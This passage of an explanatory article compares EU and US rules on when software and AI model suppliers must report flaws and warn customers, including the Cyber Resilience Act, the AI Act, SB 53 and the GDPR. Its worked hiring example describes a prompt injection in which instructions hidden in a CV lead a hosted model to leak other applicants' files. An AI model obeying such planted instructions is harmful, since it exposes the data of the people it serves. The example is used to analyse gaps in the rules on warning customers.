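Informing users does not always mean sending them a message. A recital, one of the explanatory passages that help courts interpret an EU law, suggests that a manufacturer can tell users about a severe incident by publishing the information on its website, or by contacting them directly if it is able to and the risk justifies it (Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024) reproduces the passage). *CRA reporting obligations*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, instead describes the duty as informing affected users according to risk "rather than by public disclosure". A manufacturer that has its customers' addresses would therefore be unwise to rely on a web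 page, though one without them may have few other options.

The duty also covers products that the manufacturer sold years ago and no longer supports. The manufacturer doesn't have to fix those, so some users may get a warning with no update to install. In Help Net Security's *The Cyber Resilience Act clock doesn't stop for weekends* (2026), Aurimas Bakas, chief executive of Copla, recommends a register of every version still in use and who runs it. As a test, he suggests that manufacturers pick a product they stopped selling in 2020 and ask whether they or their customer would hear first if attackers exploited it tomorrow.

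### The first three months

ENISA opened its reporting platform on 11 September 2026, the day manufacturers' duty to report began. Manufacturers have to type each notification into a web form because the first version doesn't support automatic filing, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). A manufacturer that picks the wrong country's CSIRT may have to file again.

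ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), updated in October, describes early problems with the reporting platform. It was available only in English and did not yet accept voluntary reports of flaws that nobody had exploited. Its 72-hour counter runs for 48 hours from the early warning, so if a manufacturer files that warning two hours after learning of an attack, the platform will mark its next report overdue 22 hours too soon.

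These problems concern reporting to the authorities. Much less is known about whether users are receiving any notices, and ENISA's first report on trends is not due until September 2028. Bakas thinks many boards are still preparing for December 2027, when most of the regulation takes effect, and have overlooked the duty that already applies to them.

Under one of the December 2027 rules, manufacturers will have to send out security updates without delay, with advisory messages on what users may need to do. Where technically feasible, they must also keep security updates separate from new features, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions. A covered supplier could then no longer fix a critical flaw silently, as Ollama did, by putting the fix in a routine release and leaving it out of the notes.

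Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance, explains that the regulation generally doesn't impose a manufacturer's duties on makers of free, open-source software unless they use it to earn money from something else. Offering optional paid support doesn't by itself trigger those duties. Some organisations that support open-source projects will have lighter reporting duties from December 2027.

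### Why hosted AI models mostly escape

The Cyber Resilience Act generally covers only software that runs on the user's side. A chatbot that people open in a browser, or a model that a company calls over the internet, is usually a service rather than a product. However, the Act also covers remote processing that the manufacturer is responsible for and that its product needs to work. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* gives the example of a cloud service that lets people control a smart home device.

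The distinction makes sense for fixes, because the developer of a hosted model can make them for everyone at once, but less sense for notices, because customers of a hosted model are the easiest users to contact.

### What the AI Act adds

Under the AI Act, the company that puts an AI system on the market is the system's provider. The Act's heaviest duties fall on providers of high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring and credit decisions and some safety components of regulated products.

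Article 20 comes closest to a duty to send customers a safety notice. A provider with reason to think that its high-risk system does not meet the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. These duties depend on a suspected breach of the requirements, but a model update can make a system worse at a deployer's particular task without breaching any of them.

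Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a system is dangerous even when used as instructed must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and stop using it. After a serious incident, such as a death or a breach of fundamental rights law, the deployer must immediately tell the provider first. Under Article 73, the provider then has up to 15 days to report to the authorities, 10 if somebody has died, and 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 73 does not require the provider to warn other deployers, who will hear about the incident only if Article 20 also applies.

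The May 2026 agreement postpones the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it has little to apply to until the rules defining high-risk systems take effect.

The duties on developers of general-purpose models already apply. Article 53 requires them to keep documentation up to date and make it available to companies that build the model into their own systems. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. A developer could meet this duty by revising a document that its customers have not opened since they chose the model. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers should normally provide further necessary information within 14 days of a company's request, but this is still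 pull delivery because the company has to ask. Free, open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk as the Act defines it.

Developers of models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. Article 55 requires this "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for the first report, depending on the harm. Neither the article nor the code requires developers to tell deployers about these incidents.

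### American laws and promises

California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish a report on their website whenever they release a new model or substantially change one. The report must cover matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

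SB 53 sets a high threshold for critical incidents, which include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A flaw that made an assistant leak a few hundred customers' files would probably not qualify. The law also exempts incident reports from public records requests, so deployers can't get them that way, but the state will publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

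New York's RAISE Act, as amended, will require large developers to report an incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. It too lacks a general duty to notify deployers.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow in January. Those measures might improve how companies find flaws, but they don't commit companies to telling customers about them.

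### One flaw, followed through the supply chain

Suppose a software company sells employers a program that ranks job applicants. The program runs on the employers' computers but sends each CV to a general-purpose model that its developer hosts. On Monday, a researcher tells the model's developer that instructions hidden in a CV can trick the model into making the program send other applicants' files to an outsider. On Thursday, an attacker uses this method against one employer. The employer discovers the leak on Friday morning and tells the program's maker, which confirms the attack at noon.

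| Who | Must tell | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer, after the researcher's report | Nobody | No deadline |
| Program's maker | CSIRT and ENISA (early warning) | Noon on Saturday |
| Program's maker | CSIRT and ENISA (fuller notification) | Noon on Monday |
| Program's maker | Affected employers | No fixed hour |
| Employer | Data protection authority | 72 hours after discovering the leak |
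| Employer | Applicants, if the risk to them is high | Without undue delay |

The last two duties come from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It can also bind the model developer, which is probably handling the CVs on behalf of others. If the developer finds the leak in its own logs, it must, without undue delay, tell the company it is working for. This is the developer's clearest duty to warn its customer in this example, and it arises only after somebody's data has leaked.

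The developer could lawfully say nothing about the flaw from Monday to Thursday. It might have to revise its documentation under Article 53 if the flaw changes what a customer should understand about the model's limits, but it would not have to send the revised documentation to anyone. With a day's warning, the program's maker could have blocked outgoing files until further notice.

A second gap on Friday is that twenty other companies may have built the same model into their products, and nobody has to warn them. The authorities now know about the attack, but only from one manufacturer's report, and that manufacturer may not realise that the weakness lies in the model.

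Small changes to the facts alter the duties a good deal. If employers used the program through a browser, the Cyber Resilience Act would probably not apply, and in that case the maker would have none of the Act's three duties in the table. The Act would not apply to a medical device either, because medical devices have their own rules (Penningtons Manches Cooper, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

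From December 2027, the hiring program would also count as high-risk. If the flaw meant the program no longer met the AI Act's requirements, the maker would have to tell employers about corrective action. It would also have to report the leak if it counted as a serious incident. The Act will also require the maker and the model's supplier to agree in writing what information the supplier will provide, and the maker could use that agreement to demand prompt warnings of flaws. Addleshaw Goddard already recommends such terms in contracts for software components, but a small company has little power to change a large AI developer's standard terms.

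### Should the duty to notify be wider?

The main argument for a wider duty is that the supplier often has information its customers can't get. UPS could not have known about bearing failures at other airlines unless Boeing told it, and the hiring program's maker can't see what researchers report to the model's developer. A supplier that stays silent also avoids embarrassment, while its customers bear most of the harm. Suppliers of hosted models already have their customers' addresses, so sending a notice costs little. Shipping and aviation law go much further, requiring ships' crews to listen for warnings and aircraft owners to obey airworthiness directives.

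The work involved is a better objection to tight deadlines than to notices themselves. Jones, an adviser at the security company Tanium, observes in *Cyber resilience reporting* that the engineers drafting a 24-hour report are often the same people trying to fix the flaw. Jones adds that the notice may therefore arrive before the fix, and is wasted if customers don't know which of their machines run the product. But a two-line message with a precaution takes far less time to write than a regulatory report, and customers can use it while they wait for the fix. The Cyber Resilience Act also exempts small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

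Manufacturers have more incentive to report too much than too little. A manufacturer that breaches Article 14 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but faces no similar penalty for an unnecessary notice. Mondaq's article advises manufacturers to report once too often rather than not at all. An agency with staff to sort reports can tolerate this, but taking the same approach with customers could reproduce the problem with NOTAMs, where issuers protect themselves by listing everything.

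The number of notices a customer receives depends heavily on which flaws suppliers must announce. If a business has 20 suppliers and each finds 50 flaws a year, a duty to announce every flaw would bring it 1,000 notices a year, or about four every working day. If only one flaw in 20 required the customer to act, a duty limited to those flaws would reduce this to about one notice a week.

Premature disclosure is the most serious objection, because a notice to thousands of customers is effectively public. Suppliers could also face legal risks whether they disclose or stay silent. Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners' *From PHP2Shell To NISG 2026* (2026), an Austrian law firm's article, warns that unauthorised early disclosure may lead to claims for damages. The Commission reads the Cyber Resilience Act as allowing manufacturers to withhold technical details that would help attackers, so they could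 notify customers while limiting these risks. In the hiring example, the developer could tell customers to stop the model from sending files but leave out any description of the hidden instructions.

Suppliers also fear that a notice will become evidence against them, because a customer who suffers a loss could use it to show that the supplier knew of the flaw. A supplier could in turn use the notice to blame a customer who didn't act on it. Both possibilities encourage long, defensive messages that are hard to use. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by saying in law that a prompt notice is not an admission of fault.

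A narrower duty would avoid much of this. Suppliers would have to notify only the business customers they can already contact, and only when those customers need to take a precaution or check what a system has done. They could withhold details of the attack, and delay the notice briefly if even a vague warning would do more harm than good. In the hiring example, the program's maker and the 20 other companies would probably have heard from the developer before Thursday. Their own customers would have heard only if the same duty applied to each company in the chain. People who had downloaded a free model without leaving an address would still have had to look for the warning.
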